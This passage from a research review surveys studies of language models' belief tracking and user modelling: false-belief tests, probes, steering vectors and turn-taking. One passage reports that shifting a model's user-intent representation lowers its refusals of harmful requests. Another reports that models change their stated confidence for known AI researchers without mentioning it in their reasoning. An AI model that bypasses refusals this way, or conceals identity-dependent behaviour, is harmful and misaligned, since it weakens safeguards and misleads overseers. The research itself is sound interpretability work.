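In 14 of the 41 models, the log-odds changed reliably with the character's knowledge, and always in the right direction. But the average model favoured the right place in only 56.4% of the passages, where guessing would give 50%. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%, about the same as GPT-3 in the original study. People reached 82.7%.

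Larger models were generally more accurate, and a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about eight percentage points. But in a supplementary test of seven more models, most with about 70 billion parameters, the highest accuracy was 73.4%. The predictions of all seven changed with what the character knew, although one model was right only 57.8% of the time.

Trott and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities could explain the human answers. They predicted each person's answer from a model's log-odds, the wording of the passage and the order in which it mentioned the places. For every model, the prediction improved substantially when they added whether the character had seen the move, so the log-odds did not reflect everything that people took from the story. Even the best model's log-odds explained only 26% of the variation in people's answers from one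 passage to another.

The researchers partly wanted to know whether a person could learn to reason about beliefs from language alone. Their result suggests that exposure to language can produce some of this ability but, at least in these models, not all of it. The result is weaker evidence about how a model reaches its answers, because people also got about one passage in six wrong, and the eight-point gap could simply mean that the best models do the same thing a little less reliably. The pattern of the models' errors is more informative than the size of the gap.

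### The pull of "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same passages to 17 models with between 270 million and 70 billion parameters. They reported accuracy separately for each combination of knowledge and wording in four OLMo 2 models at the end of pre-training. Converting those scores into the share of passages in which a model favoured the *original* place (the garage, in the wine story) makes the pattern easier to see:

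| Model | "thinks", character is out | "thinks", character watches | "goes to get", character is out | "goes to get", character watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |
| Perfect score | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When the prompt used "thinks", the 13B model chose the original place in 94% of the false-belief stories, but also in 81% of the stories in which the character watched the object leave it. The character's knowledge made a difference of only 13 percentage points, and most of the model's success came from the word "thinks". Someone who tested the model only on false beliefs, and only with "thinks", would see just the 94% accuracy and might conclude that it had mastered the task.

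With "goes to get", the same model scored close to chance on false beliefs, but the character's knowledge made a difference of 44 points. The model was therefore more sensitive to what the character had seen with this wording, even though its false-belief score was lower. The 32B model did better with both wordings, with a difference of 33 points for "thinks" and 58 for "goes to get". However, it still favoured the original place in about two thirds of the "thinks" stories where the character knew the object had moved.

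The 1B model barely responded to the wording or the character's knowledge. It usually favoured the object's actual location, so it scored about 75% on the stories in which the character watched.

The word "thinks" affects people's answers too, perhaps because choosing it over "knows" hints that the character is wrong, a kind of hint linguists call an anti-presupposition. Trott and colleagues' estimate of this effect in people fell almost exactly in the middle of the estimates for the 41 models. But what the character had seen had a much larger effect on people than on any of the models.

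Trott and colleagues suggest an explanation for this difference. A model can learn that "thinks" often accompanies doubtful claims because the word recurs in many texts. But it has to work out what David saw from the events of each story, which may be harder to learn from text. This explanation fits the results, although neither study tested it directly.

Post-training changed the pattern but did not remove it. Among the 17 models, training to follow instructions made false-belief cases somewhat easier when the sentence did not contain "thinks", while further training for reasoning made those cases harder. But Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the probabilities of the two places directly after the story, so the reasoning models could not write out their reasoning first. They might do much better when used as intended.

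### Adding "thinks" without the word

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then looked for the effect of "thinks" inside a post-trained model, OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They used linear steering with what they called a *think vector*, which points from the hidden states at the end of the "goes to get" passages towards those at the end of the matching "thinks" passages. They calculated the vector for each story from the other 11 stories, so that it wouldn't include details of the story being tested.

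Adding the vector to the hidden states in the middle layers, around layers 10 to 12, had much the same effect as putting "thinks" in the sentence. When the sentence contained "goes to get", adding the vector made the model do better if the character had missed the move and worse if the character had seen it. Subtracting the vector had the opposite effect. Subtracting it also helped when the sentence contained "thinks" and the character had watched the move, the hardest case for larger models.

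The experiment shows that something in the hidden states makes the model more likely to name the original place, and that it transfers between stories. It has the same effect whether David is right or wrong, so it isn't a representation of what he believes. It may not reflect the word "thinks" alone, because the paired sentences also end differently, with "in the" and "from the", and the vector will include that difference. Adding the vector to sentences that already contained "thinks" lowered false-belief accuracy, perhaps because it moved the hidden states outside their usual range.

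### When the ability appears during training

If belief tracking builds on simpler skills, those skills should appear earlier in training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones more than 80% of the time after about 25 billion tokens of training. It took at least 300 billion tokens to stay consistently above chance on false-belief tests, and its scores kept fluctuating after that.

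Rivière and colleagues followed seven base models through training. Three were OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on 3.9 to 5 trillion tokens. Four were Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, trained on only about 300 billion tokens. All four Pythia models stayed at chance, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 model, even though it was trained on trillions of tokens. Only the two larger OLMo 2 models improved, and only late in training. A model evidently needs both enough parameters and enough text, although the two families also differ in other ways, such as their training text.

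Near the end of the 13B model's training, its accuracy suddenly rose on stories in which the character is out and the last sentence says "goes to get". It was right in only 30% of these on average over the whole of training, but it finished just above chance. At about the same time, its accuracy collapsed on stories in which the character watches and the last sentence says "thinks". Both changes would be expected if the model had simply become more inclined to choose the original place. This can't fully explain the results, because the model still did well when the character watched and the last sentence said "goes to get", but it's a reason not to treat the late improvement as a new ability to track beliefs.

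### Asking about Marta

In the control described in the previous section, the last sentence is about Marta, who moved the wine and so knows where it is. When that sentence said "Marta thinks", OLMo 2 13B on average wrongly gave the garage a higher probability than the fridge. The only other model that made this error was the smallest Pythia model, which is roughly a thousand times smaller.

In a regression, the word "thinks" multiplied the odds of the wrong place by about nine. David's ignorance multiplied them by about two and a half, although it has no bearing on what Marta believes. This is hard to reconcile with the model keeping a separate record of each character's beliefs.

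These errors are harder to dismiss because the model kept track of at least part of the story. It could complete factual sentences about where an object was at the start and at the end, and it could name the person who moved it. In the wine story, this means the model could identify Marta as the person who put the wine in the fridge, yet favour the garage as the place where she thinks it is.

However, when asked who had put the object in its *first* location, the model tended to name the person who moved it later, as if Marta had put the wine in the garage. The bias remained when both questions used the same verb, so the difference between "put" and "moved" did not cause it. Working out David's belief from the events requires knowing that he left the wine in the garage. The model did best on David's beliefs but could not reliably identify what he had done, which suggests that it got at least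 some of its answers another way.

Rivière and colleagues conclude that the model may have a collection of overlapping sensitivities instead of one ability to reason about minds. That seems a fair description of a 13-billion-parameter base model, but it may not hold for larger models. The best evidence that some larger models do something more systematic comes from an experiment on their hidden states.

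### A mechanism for keeping beliefs apart

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about very simple stories. In one of them, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers found that the model reaches "coffee" in four steps:

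1. **Numbering.** The hidden states for each character, object and drink come to include a mark for whether it is the first or second of its kind. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second object and coffee is the second drink.
2. **Linking.** Attention copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the position of the word "coffee", which also holds the mark "second drink". All three marks are now in one place.
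3. **Finding the right drink.** The question mentions Carla and the cup, and attention copies their marks to the last token of the prompt. They match the marks stored at "coffee", and this match allows the last position to retrieve the mark "second drink".
4. **Finding the word.** Several layers later, the last position uses "second drink" to find "coffee" again and retrieves the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a *lookback*. It resembles using a library catalogue, where a reader first finds the shelf number and then uses it to find the book. This arrangement makes sense for a model that processes the story before the question. The model can't work out the answer to every possible question in advance, but it can store marks that make the relevant words easy to find later.

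To test these steps, the researchers copied hidden states from one story into another. They wrote a companion story in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are different, so the answer to the same question is "tea", the *first* drink. They ran the model on the original story but replaced its hidden state at the last token with the one from the companion story.

Copying the hidden state after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 test cases. By that point, the hidden state already contained the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so the model should give this answer if the copied hidden state contained only the mark "first drink" and the model then looked up that mark in the text it was given. An association between Carla and particular drinks would not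 predict this answer.

The mechanism described so far only keeps track of who did what. The task involves beliefs once the story also specifies whether one character can see the other. If Bob can't observe Carla, he has no belief about the cup, and the correct answer under the prompt's instructions is "unknown". If he can, the answer is "coffee".

The researchers found another lookback. The model stores a mark for the sentence about who can see whom in that sentence's hidden states, and later tokens carry a copy of it. Between about layers 24 and 31, the model matches the two copies and retrieves information that extends Bob's knowledge to what Carla did. Replacing both copies with those from a story in which Bob can see Carla changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Replacing only one in those middle layers did not, as expected if the copies have to match. It is less certain exactly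 what the model retrieves, but early evidence suggests it is the mark for the character whom Bob observes.

This is much stronger evidence than a correct answer because it identifies a procedure, predicts some surprising errors and produces them on demand. The analysis also covered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, so the evidence comes from more than one model.

Still, the stories are simpler than the wine story in two ways. Each container is filled only once, so a character may not know what is in it but never has a false belief about it. The text also states who can see whom, and the prompt explains that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe. In the wine story, the model has to infer from the order of events that David missed the move. The lookbacks show how a model can use information about what a character saw, but not how it infers that information.

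Prakash and colleagues also tested the 70-billion-parameter model on stories from BigToM, an existing collection of tests that does include false beliefs. They found signs of the same lookbacks at similar layers, but they call this evidence preliminary because the stories are too irregular for most of their experiments.

They also chose models that were already good at the task and analysed only the questions that those models answered correctly. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was right 95% of the time when the story did not mention who could see whom and 92% when it did. The post-trained OLMo 2 13B, whose relatives did best in the 41-model study, scored only 52% and 36%. It may lack a reliable version of the linking step, which would help explain why David's ignorance affected the base model's predictions about Marta. But Prakash and colleagues did not trace the mechanism in OLMo 2, so this is a guess.

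### Human-level scores

The highest scores come from a different kind of test, in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026). Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others think, want or feel. Street, Siy and colleagues wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters. For each story, they wrote ten statements about the characters' mental states and ten about plain facts, and half of each kind were true.

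The statements about mental states varied in *order*, the number of mental states nested inside one another. "I think you believe" is second-order, and the hardest statements were sixth-order. To score a model, the researchers added up its probabilities for "True", "true" and "TRUE", did the same for "false", and took the larger total as its answer.

| | Parameters | Mental states | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
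| LaMDA | 35 billion | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 52% | 63% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 59% | 60% |
| Flan-PaLM | 540 billion | 84% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | not disclosed | 89% | 94% |
| People | | 90% | 97% |

Flan-PaLM is PaLM with further training to follow instructions, so the further training accounts for the whole difference between their scores. It may have taught the model something about minds, but PaLM did equally badly on plain facts, which suggests that the question format caused much of its trouble. PaLM answered "true" 73% of the time when the question offered "true or false" and 47% of the time when it offered "false or true". The order made no difference to GPT-4's answers.

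Street and colleagues collected more than 29,000 human answers, then took the majority's choice on each statement as the single human answer. The human score of 90% is therefore the score of a crowd, which usually does better than its average member, so GPT-4's result may be more impressive than it looks. But each order had only 14 different statements. GPT-4 scored 93% on the sixth-order statements and people scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People did significantly better at fifth order, with 98% against GPT-4's 82%.

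Unlike the wine stories, the test also doesn't pair each story with a version in which only one character's knowledge changes, so a correct "true" can't be traced to that knowledge. Two large models from 2023 could judge complicated claims about characters as well as people, or nearly as well, but the scores don't show what information the models used.

### Small alterations

Sceptics have long suspected that models succeed on false-belief stories by relying on how such stories usually end. The classic versions appear in many textbooks and articles, so a model could learn the usual ending and answer correctly without tracking what any character saw. Such a model should answer incorrectly when a detail is changed so that the character would believe something different.

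Suppose Marta phones David while he is out and tells him the wine is now in the fridge. The story still looks like a false-belief test, but David no longer has a false belief. A model that follows the events should now predict "fridge", while one that relies on the usual plot should still predict "garage".

Michal Kosinski concluded that the models of the time could solve standard false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then altered Kosinski's examples without breaking any basic principle of reasoning about minds, and the models failed. Natalie Shapira and colleagues reported similar failures in 2024, in a paper whose title compares the models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language.

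The stories in which David watches the move work in much the same way, keeping the characters, the two places and even David's trip to buy snacks, but removing his false belief. When OLMo 2 13B favours the garage even after the words "David thinks", it makes the kind of mistake that this criticism predicts. Because post-training made the largest OLMo 2 model worse on these stories, Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that it may have learned the general structure of the test.

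They also warn against concluding that the models do no real reasoning about beliefs. A learned expectation about how such stories end could interfere with that reasoning without replacing it. The table above supports this to some extent, because what the character saw still changed the 32B model's choice in a third of the "thinks" stories and in more than half of the others. A model that relied entirely on the genre would show no such difference. Failures on altered stories therefore show that an ability is unreliable, but not that the model lacks it. Correct answers to familiar stories don't establish that the model has the ability either.

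It is less clear whether newer models still fail. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, reports that GPT-4 passes a classic test about what one character thinks another believes, but sometimes fails reworded versions. GPT-4 is now several generations old. Kouwenhoven and colleagues included more recent models, such as Qwen 3 and OLMo 3, and found the effect of "thinks" across their sample. But all the models they tested are open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and none of the studies above covers the strongest models of 2026.

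Testing those models would also raise a new problem, because they often write out their reasoning before they answer. By the final word, the context may already contain a sentence such as "David did not see Marta move the wine, so he still believes it is in the garage". A high probability for "garage" would then show that the model had used its own explanation. To learn whether it had inferred David's belief beforehand, researchers would have to measure the probabilities before the explanation begins, or examine the hidden states that produced it.

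## Do the probabilities show that a model forms a picture of the person writing?

Unlike David and Marta, the author of the wine story never appears in it, but still affects every word. British writers use "mum", doctors write "myocardial infarction" where patients write "heart attack", and a ten-year-old's next sentence will probably be shorter than a lawyer's. The author is therefore a latent variable, and a model can predict the next token better if it infers something about them. *The Persona Selection Model* lists models of agents among the especially important requirements for a strong text predictor, alongside factual knowledge, logic and common-sense physics.

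The arithmetic is the same as for the two biased coins. Suppose that after reading the message about a mum who trusts antibiotics, a reader is 80% sure that the writer is British and 20% sure that they are American. If a British writer would use "GP" as the next word 60% of the time and an American 1% of the time, the reader should give "GP" a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.48. Here too, the 80% can't be worked out from the result alone. Researchers have therefore asked models about the writer, or looked for information about the writer in the models' hidden states.

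### Guesses about strangers

In 2024, researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, a post-trained OpenAI model, essays that strangers had written for their profiles on a dating site in 2012. Each excerpt was about 300 words long. The researchers removed profiles with words that stated the author's gender, then asked the model whether the author was male or female, and put similar questions about four other traits. They used the probabilities of all the possible answers, not just the top one, and scored them with the Brier score:

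Brier score = Σₖ (pₖ − oₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability of answer k, and oₖ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. If the model gives "female" 0.8 and "male" 0.2, it scores 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 when the author is a woman and 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 when the author is a man. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. The baseline ignored the essay and used each answer's share of the whole sample as its probability.

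| Trait | Baseline Brier score | GPT-3.5 Brier score | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.27 | 50% | 86% |
| Education | 0.58 | 0.27 | 56% | 79% |
| Ethnicity | 0.44 | 0.27 | 60% | 82% |
| Age (over 30 or not) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 53% | 66% |
| Sexuality | 0.29 | 0.42 | 93% | 67% |

On age, the model was right more often than the baseline but had a slightly worse Brier score, because it was too confident when it was wrong. When the researchers adjusted its probabilities to match how often it was right, the score fell to 0.31 and the accuracy barely changed. To check that the model had not memorised the profiles, they also tested it on student essays too recent to be in its training data. Its accuracy on gender was still 80%.

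GPT-3.5 is out of date, but the study has an advantage over much of the later work because the prompt contained only a few labelled examples. The model must therefore have learned most of the connection between wording and gender during training. That connection may still be shallow, such as an association between certain hobbies and men. The model also answered a direct question, so the scores don't show that it uses the same guess when it continues a text.

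Around the same time, a researcher who writes as janus reported that a GPT-4 base model had named the blogger Gwern as the author of a 300-word comment, with a probability of about 92%. Such reports have since become common. Gwern's bibliography on the subject, the *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023), now lists several about Claude Opus 4.7, including one from 2026 whose title gives 150 words as the amount of text needed. People who publish a lot are the easiest to recognise, and few would write up a failed attempt, so these cases show that identification is possible but not how often it works.

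A researcher could measure this more directly, without asking the model a question. They could give the model a person's earlier writing and check how much lower the surprisal of that person's next text is than after a stranger's writing on the same topic. The 2024 paper proposed average surprisal as a measure of how well a model understands a user, but left the measurement to future work.

The closest results come from research on disputed authorship, where one method trains a separate language model on each candidate's writing and picks the candidate whose model assigns the disputed text the highest probability. According to the survey *Authorship identification under domain shift*, GPT-2 models trained this way beat simpler methods on a collection of blogs, but counts of short sequences did better on a second collection. So a person's earlier text helps predict their later text, though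 much of this may come from favourite words and topics. These models also learned about each author through extra training rather than by inferring the author from the context.

### Probes for the user's traits

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues tested whether a chatbot, Llama-2-Chat-13B, forms an internal picture of its user. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat role-play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, generating between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per trait. They then trained two kinds of linear probe on the chatbot's hidden states to identify the trait. *Reading* probes, applied to a prompt that asked the model about the user, were 94% to 98% accurate. *Control* probes, applied at the end of the user's own message, were 91% to 96% accurate and supplied the directions for changing the representation. The researchers took the results as evidence that the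 chatbot has an internal model of its user.

They also tried the probes on chats with 19 real people. Average accuracy was about 55% early in a chat and rose to about 80% as the chat went on. But the participants could see the readings as they typed, which may have changed how they wrote.

### How much can word counts explain?

An accuracy of 98% sounds impressive until we know how easy the task was. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The *floor* is the score that a deliberately limited description of the input can achieve, such as counts of its words. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and a probe can show that the model has added something only within that gap:

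share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

One published claim that Garg rechecked this way is that Llama-2 represents where places are. A classifier given only the spelling of each name could already predict coordinates around the world with an R² of 0.61, presumably because spelling hints at the local language. The published probe reached 0.91. The maximum is 1, so the probe recovered (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 77%, of the headroom, and most of the claim holds up. For places within New York City, spelling alone reached 0.33 and the published probes reached 0.22 and 0.36, so those scores show nothing beyond the names. The claim that Othello-GPT represents board squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" passed the check easily, with 92% of the headroom above a baseline that included who had placed each disc but not which discs had since flipped.

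The shares are approximate. The ceiling of 1 is a guess for everything except Othello, and if the true ceiling is lower, the formula understates what the model adds. A better text classifier would raise the floor and lower the shares.

For the user probes, Garg trained a linear classifier on counts of words, word pairs and short letter sequences from the same conversations:

| Trait | Guessing | Counts, whole conversation | Counts, user's turns only | Reading probe | Control probe |
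|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 91% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 95% | 97% | 95% |

The classifier had no access to a language model, yet it did about as well as the reading probes and slightly better than the control probes. With so little room for improvement, small differences in accuracy cause large changes in the share recovered, so the raw scores are a better guide here.

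When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. Garg infers that the classifier relies partly on the style of the model that wrote the conversations. The results for age and socioeconomic status support this inference better than the result for gender, for which a classifier trained on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations was only slightly more accurate (77%, compared with 76%).

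Garg concludes that the published accuracies cannot establish that the language model has a model of the user, though it may still have one. The role-players wrote the conversations to reveal each trait, so a high baseline accuracy was almost inevitable. The injectivity theorem is another reason for caution, because a probe can often recover from a hidden state whatever the text contains.

### Real conversations

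Real users rarely state their traits, and a chatbot may guess them wrong. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes a user's actual traits from the model's *revealed belief*, which is what the model assumes about the user in its later replies. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model suggests an office in Tokyo, it has revealed a belief about where the user lives.

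The researchers used PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had reported their own gender and other traits. To see which gender the model assigned to each user, they asked it for an imaginary Wikipedia infobox about the user and, separately, for an obituary. They kept the conversations where the two agreed. The type of request mattered, because when they asked Llama-3.1 for a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. This is the same kind of constant preference that the log-odds contrast removes from "garage" and "fridge".

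The researchers then trained a second copy of the model, a *decoder*, to answer questions about the first copy's hidden states. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder matched the user's reported gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the revealed belief 73% of the time, which was better than a linear probe trained on the reported genders. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the decoder matched the reported gender only 47% of the time, but the model's own answers matched it even less often, 26% of the time for free answers and 6% for multiple choice.

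These figures are much lower than the 94% for role-played users. They suggest that ordinary chats contain weaker cues, and that a probe trained on people's true traits can miss what the model has inferred about them.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used next-token probabilities to measure the model's guesses about the user. After each of about 58,000 conversations and prompts, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 traits, from income to whether the user meant harm, and recorded the probabilities of the answer letters. They rotated the options and averaged the results to cancel any preference for a particular letter.

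They also built an artificial set of messages in which users stated or strongly hinted at a trait. Probes trained on those messages scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar ones but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the natural conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on others of the same kind. Part of the drop may have occurred because the correct answer was the stated trait in the artificial set but the model's own guess in the natural one. Still, the drop is a reason not to draw conclusions about real users from artificial ones.

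Garg's objection also applies to the natural scores, because Holmov and colleagues used probes on random vectors as their lower bound, and those are much easier to beat than word counts.

The model's picture of a user also depends on how researchers measure it. When Holmov and colleagues decoded the average user from the hidden states of three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the result tended to be a European man with a middle income in all three. But in the Llama-3.1 stories discussed earlier, the user was nearly always a woman.

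### Do interventions answer the objection?

If changing a model's hidden state after it has read a message changes its reply, the model must be using something in that state. Word counts can predict a trait, but editing them at that point would not affect the reply. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the earlier work to several open models and found that steering along the directions for gender, age, education and socioeconomic status altered both the style and the content of replies. They also used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cue's effect on the output passes through a particular internal state, and concluded that the user representation plays a causal role.

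This answers part of the objection by showing that the direction affects the output, but it doesn't show that the direction represents a person. Conversations with role-played children contain simple words and talk of homework. A vector that separates them from conversations with adults might encode only simple language, and adding it would then make replies simpler even if the model had no representation of a child. The "think vector" from the false-belief experiments had a similar weakness, because it changed the answers but didn't represent what David believed.

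Holmov and colleagues used better controls. They compressed a hidden state into 128 numbers and wrote these into a second copy of the model that received only the question about the user, not the conversation. They trained the compression until the second copy gave the same answers as the first. They then changed the 128 numbers to switch one trait, for example from male to female. In Llama-3.1-8B this flipped 78% of the answers, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random vector of the same size. But it also flipped 37% of answers about the other 12 traits.

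Llama-3.1-8B normally refused 98% of a set of harmful requests. When the researchers shifted its representation of the user's intent from adversarial to benign, it refused only 62% of the same requests. Random vectors had a much weaker effect, and so did changing the user's gender.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that refusal depends partly on how the model represents the user. But most of the text they used to define bad intent came from adversarial prompts, so the direction for intent may encode how harmful the request looks rather than what the user intends. The directions for hostility, distrust of AI and low tolerance of errors also nearly coincided with the one for intent, with an average similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. A single direction for "trouble" would explain this overlap about as well as four separate representations of the user.

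Choi and colleagues adjusted hidden states until the output of a decoder that read one middle layer indicated a new trait, but the model's replies hardly changed. A decoder that read every layer did much better. Without the check on behaviour, the first decoder would have seemed to work, so interventions are valuable even when they can't establish what a direction means.

### Users whom newer models recognise

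In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of faint cues by telling the model who the user was. They put a name, an email address and a short professional background in the context, then gave the model tasks unrelated to the user's identity. For example, they asked Claude Sonnet 5 to choose an action in a dilemma and state how confident it was that it would really act that way. Its stated confidence was 5 percentage points lower for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, than for ordinary users. The average drop for 70 well-known people in AI was 1.4 points.

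Invented people with the same employers caused smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer explains some of the effect and the name adds to it. Stated confidence was lower with Askell than with ordinary users in 22 of 24 models from six families, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. The user's identity appeared in less than 3% of the written reasoning from the newest Claude and GPT models, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.5.

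The experiment is good evidence that current models treat some users differently without saying so. It doesn't test whether they can infer a user's identity or traits from the writing, because the context already included that information. The confidence figures are also percentages the models wrote, not next-token probabilities.

### Data that would decide the question

Garg suggests testing for a user model on data where the wording does not cue the trait. Taken literally, this is impossible, because a chatbot receives nothing but the wording. The data need cues that a reader can interpret but that word counts miss. Four short messages show how this could work:

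| | The writer is the teacher | The writer is the pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Writer first | I'm the teacher and Sam is the pupil. | I'm the pupil and Sam is the teacher. |
| Sam first | Sam is the pupil and I'm the teacher. | Sam is the teacher and I'm the pupil. |

Every word and every pair of neighbouring words occurs equally often in both columns, so a linear classifier that adds up points for words and pairs gives the columns the same average score and can't separate them. If a linear probe on the hidden states could separate them, even for roles it wasn't trained on, the model would have linked the role to the writer and not just to the text. The probability of "pupils" relative to "teacher" after "You could ask your" should also rise when the writer is the teacher. OLMo 2 13B's mistakes about Marta suggest that some models would fail this test.

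These messages state the role outright, so they test only whether the model keeps track of who is who. To test whether it infers traits, researchers would need writing from real people who have reported their traits and who all write about the same topics. They could train both the probe and the word-count classifier on some topics and test them on others, where neither could rely on the writers' favourite subjects. A similar test separated the two methods in Garg's analysis of probes for true and false statements. A text classifier trained on comparisons of numbers did no better than chance on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reached 97%.

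Cases where the model gets the writer wrong would be the most useful. If a 60-year-old writes like a student and the chatbot treats them as one, a probe that outputs "student" is following the model's inference, although word counts may also predict "student". Researchers could then change the representation to "60-year-old" and see whether the advice, examples and assumptions about money all change to fit, while unrelated traits stay the same. A direction that encoded only simple language or a suspicious tone would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

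## How do probabilities and internal states change over a conversation?

Most of the experiments so far measured a model once, at the end of a fixed text. A conversation keeps growing, and each message can change what the earlier ones suggest about the speakers. If a model tracks the conversation, its probabilities and hidden states should change as messages come in.

### Whose turn is it?

The simplest thing to track is who speaks next. The probabilities show this directly if the vocabulary includes a token that marks a change of speaker. In *TurnGPT*, Ekstedt and Skantze (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2 on conversation transcripts with a speaker token at the start of every turn. The probability of a speaker token after any word is the model's estimate of how likely it is that the turn has ended.

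In one example, one person mentions a meeting in the park, the other asks when they will meet again, and the first replies "tomorrow". After the question, "tomorrow" is a complete answer, and the model assigned a fairly high probability to a change of speaker. Without the question, the probability was much lower, because people who open a turn with "tomorrow" usually have more to say.

The researchers removed punctuation and capitals because these would have revealed many turn endings. They scored the model by averaging the share of real turn endings it detected and the share of other positions it correctly identified as not being endings, so guessing would give 50%. On spoken conversations, the model scored 82%, against 75% for an older type of neural network and 68% for a method based on pairs of word types, such as noun and verb. The model's score fell most when it received none of the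 earlier turns.

Transcripts only show where somebody started speaking, though, and listeners let many opportunities pass. In *Large Language Models Know What To Say But Not When To Speak*, Umair, Sarathy and de Ruiter (2024) played 55 turns from unscripted conversations to 118 people, who said "hmm" or "yes" wherever they felt they could respond. The researchers then gave post-trained models the words up to each point and asked whether a listener could respond there. The best model, GPT-4 Omni, scored about 0.15 on a scale where 1 means finding every opportunity without a false alarm.

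These models had to answer a question, which may have hidden something that their probabilities would have shown. Umair and de Ruiter (2026), in *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking*, compared both approaches on the same recordings, with a score that penalises false alarms more heavily:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Asking a model (best result) | 0.22 |
| Training a model on the task (best result, on a fifth of the turns) | 0.27 |
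| Sudden changes in next-token entropy | 0.32 |
| Sudden changes in the meaning of possible continuations | 0.55 |

About 16% of the positions were real opportunities, so marking every position would score roughly 0.19, and asking scored barely higher. Entropy is the average surprisal of the next token, and it is high when many tokens are plausible. For the last method, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 25 continuations after each word, and a separate model turned them into vectors to measure how much their meanings differed. Two continuations per word worked almost as well.

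The continuations probably did better because entropy treats two ways of wording the same thing as different outcomes. The continuations also extend beyond the next token, which earlier experiments found to be a poor summary of what a model will predict later. But neither study measured the probability of an end-of-turn token, so it is unclear how well TurnGPT's method would find the opportunities that listeners didn't take.

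### How evidence about a speaker adds up

A conversation also reveals what kind of person is speaking. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly a model adopts a persona from examples. It asked post-trained models whether they would say things like "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want." Before the question, the prompt contained up to 128 similar questions, answered as a persona such as a psychopath would answer them. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half of the questions and "No" to the other half, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating the most common answer.

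The researchers also steered the models by adding a vector that pointed towards the persona. They describe the combined effect with one formula:

log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- N is the number of examples in the context.
- m is the steering strength, and a is how much each unit of steering shifts the log-odds.
- b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering. It is negative if the persona is unlikely at first.
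- γ sets how much evidence the examples provide.
- α sets how quickly extra examples lose their effect. If α is 0, every example counts equally.

This is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form, which adds the evidence to the starting log-odds instead of multiplying the starting odds by it. The researchers interpret steering as a change in the starting log-odds because it should shift the log-odds by the same amount regardless of context.

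Suppose that b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, and that steering, when used, adds 3. The exponent 1 − α is then 0.5, so the evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples:

| Examples | Log-odds, no steering | Probability | Log-odds, with steering | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −3 | 5% |
| 4 | −3 | 5% | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 3 | 95% |
| 36 | 3 | 95% | 6 | 99.8% |

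The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

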